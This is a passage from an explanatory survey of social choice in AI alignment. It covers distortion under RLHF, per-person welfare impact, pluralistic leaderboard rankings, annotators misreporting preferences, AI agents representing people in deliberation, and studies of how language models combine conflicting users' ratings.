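Developers often have annotators compare answers written by the starting model, which prevents the mismatch in the example. Gölz and colleagues left RLHF's distortion in that case an open question. The verdict on RLHF is also disputed. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 workshop paper titled *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited: RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*.

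All these bounds describe the worst possible population, and a real one may lose far less. They also average over everyone, so a method can meet its bound while serving a small group badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, address this with a version of NLHF that can give different answers to different users, based on possibly overlapping groups that the developer names in advance. With enough comparisons, every group gets the guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the best single mix of answers for that group.

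They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the results on held-out ratings. The worst-served group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF, so it got about 93% of its best achievable average instead of 78%. Even a distortion of 1.28 is modest, but coffee probably divides people less sharply than college aid does. A college chatbot with access to each user's income could show the grant only to those who need it, which would raise average utility by 2 units instead of 1.2. But if the groups are unrelated to preferences, the worst-case bound cannot improve.

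### Measuring each person's gain or loss

Distortion gives one number for a whole population. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out what a deployed model does for each person. They describe every answer by a list of features and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The model has weights too, and when it chooses between two answers it picks the first with probability σ(α·θ), where α is the difference between the answers' features and θ is the model's weights. Its impact vector is

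ψ = average over questions of (σ(α·θ) − ½) α

The impact vector ψ measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would. Person n's welfare, also relative to a coin toss, is the inner product θₙ·ψ, which is the sum of the person's weights, each multiplied by the matching entry of ψ.

The only feature in the college example is whether the answer mentions the grant. If annotators are decisive, the fitted model mentions it 20% of the time, 30 percentage points less often than a coin toss would, so the impact is −0.3. High-income users have a weight of −1 and gain 0.3, while low-income users have a weight of 10 and lose 3. Average welfare is −0.36, so users would on average do better with a coin toss. A model that always mentioned the grant would have an impact of 0.5 and an average welfare of 0.6.

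Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that pooled RLHF gives everyone the same expected welfare as a lottery that answers each question by picking an annotator at random and following that person's choice. The result assumes that the questions in training match those in deployment, and that the deployed model reproduces the fitted probabilities. Real RLHF usually doesn't meet the second assumption, because the final optimisation step pushes the model towards the highest-scoring answers. In the college example, strong optimisation would cut mentions of the grant from 20% to almost none.

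### Who gains and who loses in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual weights from four existing datasets in which people chose which patient should get a kidney, who should receive donated food, which chatbot answer they preferred, or which group of characters to save at another's expense in a trolley problem. The table shows how much average welfare is lost by following a random participant instead of the model that maximises average welfare. In theory, pooled RLHF approaches the same result when annotators are decisive and carry equal weight on every question.

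| Dataset | Average welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so 0.66 means a split of 83% to 17%. The loss was larger where majorities were narrower. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on whether each feature was good or bad but differed over how much it mattered. The welfare loss was still larger for the food choices than for the chatbot choices, where people often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad too. People who agree on that for every feature can still disagree about trade-offs between features. The food data come from only 19 participants, so the estimated loss is less certain than the one for chatbot answers,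 which is based on 2,387.

Welfare varied widely among those 2,387 annotators under pooled RLHF. People whose weights point against the model's impact vector did worse than they would have with a coin toss. Pooling is not the only cause. Some people also lost out under the model that maximises average welfare, because a single model cannot satisfy people who want opposite things.

A developer can limit the harm by maximising average welfare subject to a minimum for every individual. In the chatbot data this removed the worst losses, but average welfare fell as the minimum rose. Most of that fall came from accommodating a few people who would otherwise have been below the minimum, which considerably reduced everyone else's welfare. Whether to accept this loss is an ethical question, but the impact vector shows how large it is. The loss can't be calculated from pooled comparisons alone, because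 the calculation needs each person's weights.

### How far the linear assumption carries

These results depend on utility being a weighted sum of the chosen features. To test this assumption, Wojtowicz and colleagues added a squared term for each feature, so that the value of extra years of life, for example, could level off. They then compared how well the linear and quadratic versions predicted choices not used to fit them.

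The quadratic version was clearly better only for kidneys, where it raised accuracy from 87.8% to 89.1% and improved predictions for 56 of 77 people. With chatbot answers, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.3%, but the predicted probabilities became less reliable. With food and trolley problems, the extra terms made predictions worse, probably because each person had made too few choices to estimate them. The welfare results changed little: deploying the best linear model when utilities were quadratic lost 1.1% of welfare for kidneys and at most 4.0% in the other datasets.

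This is good evidence that curvature in these features matters little, but weaker evidence that the individual estimates are right. For trolley problems, the linear version predicted only 60.1% of held-out choices. Its log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 it would have scored by predicting 50% every time. The welfare figures for that dataset therefore rest on poor estimates of what individuals want. The kidney results are much more secure. The linear version got 89.9% of repeated questions right, and because people sometimes changed their own answers, no model of an individual could have exceeded 93.1%.

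Adding squared terms also cannot reveal a missing feature. The chatbot analysis reduces each answer to 15 features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 are enough in practice. If some people care about something that isn't on the list, their losses won't appear in the impact vector.

### Leaderboards can shut out a large minority

Developers and customers also use pooled comparisons to rank whole language models. On the website LMArena, users submit a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. LMArena fits Bradley-Terry scores to the votes and publishes the ranking. The distortion results apply here too, so the top-ranked model may be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues also worry that LMArena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues,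 2026) describes a scoring method that gives less weight to votes on frequently shown pairs, which should correct for much of this imbalance.

Haghtalab and colleagues identify a different problem. Suppose 60% of users rank six models in the order 1 to 6, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Bradley-Terry scores put the models in the majority's order. Users who try the top three to find one they like will do well if they are in the majority, but the other 40% will find only the three models they like least.

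A leaderboard could avoid this without choosing between the two groups. Moving model 6 up to second place would put everyone's favourite in the top two. Haghtalab and colleagues turn this idea into a standard called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. The top three in the example fail because 40% of users, more than the permitted third, prefer model 6 to all of them. A ranking meets the standard if its top k models are locally stable for every k.

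They tested Bradley-Terry rankings on simulated users, built from LMArena votes on 20 leading models. Each group of users had preferences centred on the ranking for one category of prompt. When users within a group largely agreed, the top four models and the top five failed the standard. With more variation, only the top five failed. With a great deal of variation, neither did, because no large group agreed enough to be excluded. The simulation shows that the failure can occur with realistic differences between categories, but it does not measure how many real LMArena users are affected.

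Haghtalab and colleagues designed two alternative ranking methods that passed in all of these simulations. One also has a looser mathematical guarantee, which is that the share of users who prefer an excluded model can exceed 1/k, but only by a constant factor. Both methods ask each user for several comparisons and choose the later ones based on earlier answers, so the researchers could not run them on LMArena's stored votes. Better analysis of pooled votes cannot replace those extra questions, because the researchers were able to construct a second population that has exactly the same vote share on every pair as the 60/40 population, but in which everybody's favourite is already in the top three.

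## Can a participant gain influence by misreporting preferences?

So far we have assumed that participants report their preferences honestly. A participant who cares about the result may do better by lying, and there is a simple way to do this under the Borda count, which reward models follow under idealised conditions.

### Ranking a strong rival last

In the five-person example, three people rank A over B over C and two rank B over C over A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B beats A by 7 to 6. If one person in the majority pretends to rank B last, B loses a point and ties with A. If a second person does the same, A wins by 6 to 5, and both liars get their favourite answer.

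The trick can backfire. If all three people in the majority rank B last, the other two can no longer make B win, but they can stop A by ranking C first. C then wins with seven points to A's six and B's two, although all five people prefer B to C.

An annotator can misreport in the same way by marking C as better than B. If two of the three people in the majority do this, the share preferring B to C falls from 100% to 60%, and A's fitted score goes from 0.31 below B's to 0.27 above it. The false labels don't involve A, the winning answer, so an auditor who checked only A's comparisons would find nothing wrong.

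To lie this precisely, an annotator has to know that A is a candidate and that B is its main rival. Someone who judges a few isolated pairs usually knows neither. A general aim, such as making a chatbot favour one political party, is easier to pursue because the annotator can apply the same bias to every pair.

Switching to another voting rule does not remove the problem. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If voters may submit any ranking and at least three options can win, then either one fixed voter always gets their favourite or some voter can sometimes gain by lying. A rule is called strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by lying.

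### Exaggerating a mild preference

Annotators who always mark the answer they prefer can also gain influence by hiding any hesitation, because pooled training treats hesitation as weak preference.

Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that when choices are noisy, annotators always gain by overstating how strongly they feel, and they gain more the more they overstate. In this case, the model's impact vector, which measures how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin toss would, is the average of the impacts that each annotator's reported preferences would produce alone. An annotator who exaggerates pulls this average towards their own preferences.

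In the college example with a β of 4.6, the grant answer wins only 51% of all comparisons, and that majority depends on high-income users picking it 39% of the time. If one in thirty of those users always picked the other answer, the grant answer would fall below 50% and lose, even though no single label would be false.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also proved that pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof when everyone's labels record only which side they are on, because annotators then can't exaggerate how strong their preferences are. Labels in the Borda example also record only a side, but lying still helps there because the trained model is used differently. In the proof, the model chooses between two answers at a time, with the fitted probabilities, and faces the same pairs as in training, so an annotator who falsely marks C above B will get C instead of B more often. In the Borda example, the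 system always gives the top-scoring answer, so the lie about C does the annotator no harm. Chatbot training strongly favours high-scoring answers, which makes it more like the Borda example.

### What strategyproof protocols have in common

According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, a protocol is strategyproof exactly when it is equivalent to offering each person a menu of possible model behaviours that depends only on other people's reports, then selecting the behaviour that the person ranks highest in their own report. Someone who lies therefore faces the same menu and can only get the same behaviour or a worse one.

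A majority vote between two answers among five people works this way. If the other four split evenly, the fifth person's menu contains both answers, and otherwise it contains one. The Borda count does not work this way. In the example, given what the other four report, one person in the majority can cause either a win for B or a tie between A and B. That person prefers the tie, but ranking the answers honestly makes B win.

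The menu description does not provide a method for building such a protocol, and listing all of them is a long-standing open problem. Wojtowicz and colleagues identify two kinds.

One is voting query by query, where each person takes a side on every question the deployed model will face and a rule such as majority vote settles each question separately. The rule must never make an answer less likely because it got more votes, and it must follow a unanimous vote. A false vote can then only hurt the voter on that question and has no effect on the others. However, a strong preference counts no more than a weak one. In the college example, majority voting always leaves the grant out, which puts average welfare 0.6 units below a coin toss. Always mentioning the grant would put it 0.6 units above. The proof also assumes that a person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare on each question.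 A chatbot constantly gets new questions that nobody has voted on, so the developer would have to predict everyone's votes.

The other is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery, with odds fixed in advance, and follows that person's preferences. Drawing a new person for each question has the same expected impact. Developers don't have to run an actual lottery, because Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a single model with varied answers can match its expected impact exactly or as closely as desired.

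This protocol loses welfare because it does not search for a compromise that suits everyone fairly well. The losses were 15.7% to 41.8% in the four datasets discussed earlier. It can lose almost all of the achievable welfare in the worst case, for example when a small group cares intensely and a large majority mildly disagrees, though none of the four datasets has that structure. However, it spread welfare more evenly between people than ordinary pooled RLHF did when people chose decisively.

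The odds of the lottery still determine how much influence each person has. Pooled RLHF has such odds too, although developers may never state them. They depend on who joins the annotator pool and how many comparisons each person labels, so an honest annotator can gain influence by labeling more.

### Taking the median of individual estimates

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that keep each annotator's comparisons separate and estimate how much that person values each feature of an answer. These methods are also open to manipulation. Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. The first answer scores 0.5 on both features, and the second scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth. A method that maximises total utility picks the first answer, which has a total of 1 compared with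 0.75 for the second. But if the annotator who cares about detail labels as though they also disliked warmth, the two reported views on warmth cancel out and the method picks the second answer. That annotator's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other's falls from 0.5 to 0.

Fully preventing participants from gaining by misreporting can greatly reduce average utility. Using the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility. With five annotators, a method that always obeys one of them reaches this worst case, about a fifth, when that person's favourite answer is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the other four, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to all five.

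The proposed alternative is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each person's weights from that person's own comparisons and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. The median limits the effect of exaggeration because someone whose weight is above the median cannot raise it by claiming a higher weight.

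To avoid the 1/k limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues have to assume that the model can adjust the average amount of each feature independently, so that more warmth never requires less detail. Honest reporting would then be each annotator's best strategy if the method had everyone's exact reported weights. With limited data, the method estimates those weights with some error, so an annotator could still gain by lying. The upper bound on that gain roughly halves when each annotator supplies four times as many comparisons.

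They also argue that the method approaches the best achievable average utility as the number of annotators and comparisons grows. This argument relies on the median preference being close to the average, which need not be true. In the college example, the median weight on mentioning the grant is −1 and the average is 1.2, so the median method would leave the grant out no matter how many students took part.

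### Agents that argue on people's behalf

Systems that accept natural language offer other ways to gain influence. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that represent people in a group discussion. Each agent interviews the person it represents. Five agents then post one message each per round, while another AI, the Policy Writer, drafts and revises a joint policy.

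When the task was to write a policy in free text, the agents representing simulated people agreed almost immediately. The researchers therefore changed the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

The researchers measured influence in 5,947 deliberations between agents representing simulated people, by comparing each person's preferred budget with the group's final one. Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the preferred percentages. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and Claude Opus 5 had the most of the five models tested. Instructions to argue logically or emotionally made no significant difference. In this setting,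 exaggerating the percentages helped less than stating them accurately.

In a second run of 6,000 deliberations, using only Google's Gemini models, the final budget was 6.2 percentage points closer to a person's preferences when they had an agent in the group than when they did not. Every ten extra words per message added 0.36 points, and every step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. Over the full range tested, either instruction added more than 3 points, about half the benefit of having an agent at all. These advantages were measured in groups whose agents had different instructions, and they would presumably shrink if everyone gave their agent the same ones.

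Anthis and colleagues then recruited 746 people in the US, who each tried three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed them and took their place in the discussion. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget without any discussion. Average satisfaction, out of 10, was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single AI.

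On a longer satisfaction questionnaire, agents closed 68% of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion. On a questionnaire about the fairness of the procedure, they closed 82%, and the remaining shortfall was not statistically significant. On simple ratings out of 10, they closed only a little over half the gap.

A process can seem fair even if some people have more influence than others. Participants with less cooperative agents also more strongly preferred being represented to speaking for themselves, so people may well choose the settings that give them an advantage. Four in five participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving every agent a fixed speaking allowance, but they have not tested whether this evens out influence.

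### Do real annotators misreport?

The theorems show that annotators can benefit from misreporting their preferences, but not how often they do it. Kleine Buening and colleagues motivate their work with a hypothetical case in which labellers amplify a bias they favour. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that existing methods for adjusting annotators' weights over time largely assume that annotators report truthfully.

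In an experiment reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), participants who knew that their responses would train an AI changed their behaviour to teach it to make fair offers. They were playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. They changed their behaviour whether or not they could benefit from the training themselves. According to a WashU news article on the study, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024), they did so even when it cost them money, and the researchers did not ask about their motives. The study does not show annotators lying to get an advantage over one another, but it undermines the assumption that feedback records what people would otherwise choose.

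Deliberate lies would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary inconsistency. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They attribute such inconsistency to people having no settled opinion or reading questions differently, rather than to strategy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators failed to notice when researchers swapped their recorded preferences, and that the resulting unstable labels did not visibly change the standard measures of reward model quality. Deliberately false labels could escape notice in the same way.

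Developers can try to prevent misreporting by screening annotators. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI, in work published in 2022, generally turned away labellers who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Such a test may exclude careless or openly hostile applicants, but it also excludes honest people whose preferences differ from the researchers', and a strategic annotator could pass it and lie afterwards.

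## What does a language model do when given conflicting preferences and no rule?

In August 2026, Du tested how GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus combine conflicting preferences given in a prompt. The main test used only preference profiles on which the additive rule, which picks the option with the highest total rating, disagrees with least misery, which picks the option whose lower rating is highest.

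### Cases that separate the rules

In one of these profiles, the two users rated five options from 0 to 10:

| Option | First user | Second user | Total | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The additive rule picks C, which one user loves and the other barely tolerates, and least misery picks D, which both find middling. Nobody has a reason to pick A, B or E, because D is at least as good for both users. When the users let the model choose the method, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended C, and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended D.

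Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, gave four small open models random ratings for 1,500 invented groups of four people and asked for a list of ten recommendations for each group, without naming a rule. They compared each list with those that established rules would produce. Llama, Mistral and Phi generally came closest to the additive rule. Gemma came closest to "most pleasure", which picks the option with the highest single rating.

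But the scores were close together. With 25 items to choose from, Llama scored 0.92 against the additive rule and 0.82 against least misery, while a random list scored 0.67 against either. Different rules often lead to the same recommendations, so a high score doesn't show which rule a model followed, or whether it followed one at all.

### Who chooses the rule

Du presented every profile under three conditions. In the unspecified condition, the user asked only for a joint recommendation. In the retained condition, the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, and to consult the user first if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In the delegated condition, the user authorised the model to choose a reasonable approach, make a recommendation and briefly explain it.

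Half of the 2,000 profiles were synthetic, with whole-number ratings drawn at random. The other half came from MovieLens, a collection of real film ratings, and paired users who had rated the same five films. The two rules disagreed on 600 profiles in each half, and the rest served as controls. The table shows how often each model committed to one option when the rules disagreed:

| Model | Unspecified | Retained by users | Delegated to the model |
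|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 100% |

The 0.08% is a single response out of 1,200. In nearly all the others under the retained condition, the models explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to choose an approach. They can therefore explain the disagreement clearly, but they seldom ask users to choose unless instructed to. The retained prompt came close to describing the desired response, so this result shows that the models follow instructions well but leaves open whether they can judge for themselves when to ask.

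In the controls, when both users had the same favourite, GPT recommended it 100% of the time, Claude 98.5% and Qwen 82.8%. This rules out the simpler explanation that the retained prompt made the models reluctant to recommend anything.

The models differed much more when the users had different favourites but the two witness rules agreed on a winner. GPT committed in 1.0% of these cases, Qwen in 20.3% and Claude in 65.3%. It isn't obvious which behaved best. Suppose two users give one restaurant a 6 and a 7, and another a 10 and a 0. Both witness rules pick the first restaurant, but "most pleasure" picks the second, so it could be reasonable to ask before committing.

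Models also settle conflicts between instructions without mentioning them. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller. When the researchers asked whether the roles were compatible, 96% of responses raised a conflict or tension. When the models had an ordinary task to do, half of the answers did not mention any conflict or tension. About 45% of answers followed one role and dropped the other. Another 30% were compromises, but 35% of those still leaned to one side.

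Across all eight pairs of roles, the one-sided answers split almost evenly, 52% to 48%, but within some pairs they strongly favoured one role. For example, they favoured the buyer over the seller by 34 percentage points. The roles were instructions in a single prompt rather than the wishes of real people, and another language model classified the answers, so the study is only indirect evidence about how models combine people's preferences.

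*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that developers build current agents for a single user and give them no built-in procedure for resolving conflicts of interest between several users.

### The choices do not follow either rule reliably

Du next looked at which option the models picked. The table gives the share of recommendations that matched the additive winner on profiles where the rules disagreed. Nearly all the other recommendations matched the least-misery winner.

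| Model | Synthetic, unspecified | Synthetic, delegated | Films, unspecified | Films, delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.9% | 52.8% | 26.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 59.2% | 81.0% | 60.9% | 86.0% |

Predicting GPT's film choices by adding up ratings, as its synthetic results in the unspecified condition might suggest, would have given the wrong film in 44% of cases. The cause could be the different rating scale, which runs from half a star to five stars for films, or the patterns in real people's ratings that random numbers don't have. The audit cannot separate these two effects.

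Delegation had no consistent effect either. It moved Claude and Qwen towards the additive winner in both settings, but it moved GPT away from that winner on synthetic profiles and made no reliable difference to GPT's choices on films. The delegated prompt also asked for an explanation, which may account for some of the change.

When Du told each model which of the two rules to apply to 250 of the synthetic profiles, all three models found the right winner in all 1,500 trials, so poor arithmetic does not explain these results.

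The models' choices were also inconsistent. When Du ran the same prompt twice, without specifying who should decide, GPT picked a different option for 8.0% of profiles, Qwen for 10.0% and Claude for 20.4%. Describing the options as restaurants raised the rate to 15.2% for GPT and 17.6% for Qwen, but left Claude's about the same, at 20.0%.

These figures allow a rough check on whether the models were choosing at random. If a model picked the additive winner with the same probability p on every profile, and the least-misery winner otherwise, two runs would differ in 2p(1 − p) of cases. With the synthetic shares in the table, that gives 9% for GPT, 49% for Claude and 48% for Qwen. GPT's actual rate is close to 9%, so its departures from the additive rule on synthetic profiles could be random. Claude and Qwen changed their choices far less often than the formula predicts, so their choices must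 have depended on something about each profile that neither witness rule describes.

The audit shows only that neither witness rule describes any of the three models across both settings. A more complicated rule could still fit some of the choices. For example, a rule that multiplies the two ratings would pick D in the five-option case, by 16 to 9, but would make the same choice as the additive rule on other profiles. Du also warns against treating the shares as stable policies.

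A model might also switch between several patterns. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that a mixture of several rankings predicts a model's own pairwise choices better than a single ranking. If a model does switch, its average answer can look stable while individual users get quite different answers. The paper is about models' own preferences, and nobody has yet shown that the same explanation holds when models combine people's preferences.

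Du's cases are also simpler than most real decisions. They involve two users, numerical ratings and a single exchange, with no chance to negotiate or explain a low rating. The analysis treats a 7 from one person as equal to a 7 from another. The film users rated their films separately, without expecting to choose one together.

### Asking for fairness instead of a rule

A user might try to resolve conflicting preferences by asking for a fair result. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) tested this in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*. They asked three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to divide a set of objects fairly among several people, given how much each person valued each object.

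The divisions achieved 92% to 94% of the highest possible total value, but they were very unequal. The measure of inequality compares how much each person valued their own share with how much they valued each other person's share after one object was removed from it. In the worst comparison within each group, a person's own share was worth on average only 17% to 36% as much to them as the other person's reduced share. A standard algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values scored 100% on this measure and still achieved 86% of the highest possible total.

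*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models of that generation maximised total welfare unless someone explicitly asked for fairness. The best way to get a particular kind of fairness was to state it as a mathematical condition without using the word "fair". GPT-4o and Gemini then met the condition more reliably, even when it conflicted with high total welfare, but Claude still tended to favour total welfare.

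Newer models do not necessarily share this habit. In Du's unspecified condition, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the film with the highest total only 26.9% of the time. However, choosing one film together is a different task from dividing objects.

Factors unrelated to anyone's preferences can also change how a model weighs total welfare against equality. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), models assigned work to a simulated community over many rounds. Limiting the length of their output made them favour total welfare more strongly, while threats or temptations in the prompt could lead them to more equal but less efficient results.

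### Larger groups make named rules harder to apply

Du's models applied both rules perfectly, but each profile contained only ten ratings. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, told four small open models exactly which rule to apply. They tested the models on 1,000 groups of two, four or eight people with 5 to 50 options, so a profile could contain up to 400 ratings.

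Phi-4, the largest and most accurate of the four models, was almost always right with up to 80 ratings. The accuracy of all four declined from 100 ratings onwards. Across the whole test, the models were most accurate on "most pleasure" (82%) and least accurate on the two rules that Du later used, the additive rule (62%) and least misery (58%). "Most pleasure" requires only finding the largest number in the table, whereas the other two require a calculation for every option.

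The layout of the ratings mattered a great deal. The table shows Phi-4's accuracy with 50 options:

| Ratings in the profile | Grouped by option | Grouped by person |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% |

Grouping by option probably helped because it puts the numbers that the model has to add or compare next to each other. Showing the model three worked examples helped even more, raising its average accuracy across these large groups from 57% to 85%. Asking it to explain its answer made little difference.

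These were compressed models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so their limits are weak evidence about the best current systems. But more capable models have also struggled with larger inputs. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, asked models to count how many people preferred one option to another. With 50 people who each ranked 50 options, GPT-5.2 was always right, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 90% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 70% of the time. With 100 people and 100 options, their accuracy fell to 40%, 57% and 13% respectively. The wrong answers were usually off by a few people, which can be enough to change the result of a close contest.

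Letting the models write and run code eliminated the errors caused by group size. When models work without code, a surprising recommendation for a large group is harder to audit, because it could reflect either a different way of weighing people's wishes or a miscount.

### Definite answers to questions that preferences leave open

Hosseini and colleagues were mainly interested in questions that have no determined answer. Suppose someone ranks pizza first, then sushi, ramen and salad. The ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have pizza and salad or sushi and ramen, because it doesn't show how much more they like pizza than sushi, or ramen than salad.

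GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B nearly always gave a definite answer to such questions. They picked the bundle containing the single best item, even when the alternative contained more than 20 items, and rarely presented this as an assumption. They almost always answered correctly when one bundle was clearly better, so their difficulty was in identifying which questions were open.

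The same tendency also affects counts across a group. Some people in the counting test had ranked only one of the two options. An omission might mean that the person dislikes the option or has never considered it, but many of the wrong answers counted these people as preferring the option they had ranked. With 50 people, this accounted for 83% of GPT-5.2's errors and 89% of Gemini's. In a real group decision, an option could therefore lose support because some people had not yet ranked it.

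Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped with some tasks and caused new mistakes in others. In one test, the models read a list of pairwise preferences and sometimes had to infer an indirect one, such as A over C from A over B and B over C. On the densest lists, Claude went from never recognising an open question, one the list didn't settle, to always recognising it, but its accuracy on long chains that did have an answer fell from 100% to 33%. Running code did not help with open questions about bundles, because the models wrote their assumptions into the program.

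The form of the task also affected which solutions the models chose or produced. When Hosseini and colleagues asked for an allocation or a matching without naming a goal, the models usually attempted the textbook algorithm for that type of problem. When the researchers showed them several finished allocations and asked which they preferred, the models chose the one with the highest total welfare far more often. An auditor who tests a model with a menu of options may therefore learn little about what it does when it has to produce its own solution.

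### Training a model to choose among rules

Developers could train a model to choose a rule that people would approve of, instead of leaving it to use whichever rule it uses by default. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile tried this in *Consensus vs. Dissent* (July 2026). They started with an existing survey in which 288 people had rated restaurant recommendations for invented groups. The participants rated whether each recommendation was fair to everyone, whether it would satisfy the group and whether the members would agree on it.

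The researchers used these ratings to train two small open models, Llama and OLMo, to give similar ratings. Because the survey contained no reasons, a larger model, DeepSeek, wrote plausible ones for the training data. The trained OLMo model came closest to the human ratings and became the judge in the final system, which works as follows:

1. Six established rules each produce a recommendation from the group's ratings.
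2. The trained model rates each recommendation five times for fairness, satisfaction and consensus.
3. The system averages those ratings and uses the rule whose recommendation scored highest.

Of 16 test groups, the system picked the additive rule for six, a rule in which members take turns choosing for four, and the other four rules for the remaining six. This design helps auditors because ordinary code applies the rules and the system can record which one it used. The learned judgement affects only the choice among the six rules.

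The researchers then asked 284 new participants to rate the recommendations on a scale from −3 to 3. Each participant saw recommendations from only one rule or from the new system:

| Method | Fairness | Satisfaction | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the rule | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Members take turns | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Additive | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Least misery | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

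The other three rules scored lower on all three questions. The new system had the highest average scores for fairness and consensus, but its lead was small. The overall differences between methods were statistically significant only for consensus. The evidence is stronger for groups divided into two camps, where the system beat the additive rule on both fairness and consensus. Adapting the rule to the group may therefore help most when the group is split.

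It is less clear how well the model predicts people's judgements of a particular recommendation, because Waterschoot and colleagues compared the overall spread of its ratings with that of human ratings. A model could match that spread and still give high scores to recommendations that people consider unfair. The participants were also outsiders judging invented groups, and people affected by a decision may judge it differently.

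## Do AI-written group statements give minorities their share?

The tests described so far gave models a fixed list of options. In a political discussion, people state their views in their own words, and a group that wants a joint position has to write one. An AI system that drafts this statement affects both how much each person's view counts and which statements the group can choose from.

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) developed and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, as they report in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

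### From private opinions to a group statement

Groups usually had five members, who never spoke to each other directly. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in rounds of about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 drafts, based on what that person wrote.
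4. A fixed voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winning drafts. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks the group's statement.
6. The participants write critiques of that statement. The machine uses them to draft revised statements, and the group votes again.

The Schulze method picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of wins, rating each chain by its narrowest win. Tessler and colleagues chose the method because near-identical drafts do not split the vote.

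The Schulze method is the only stated rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's, and an auditor who had the rankings could recompute every winner. But models trained on earlier groups write the drafts and predict how participants would rank them, so the first vote is an exact count of predicted rankings, not real ones. Participants rank the drafts themselves in the second vote, but they see only the drafts that got through the first.

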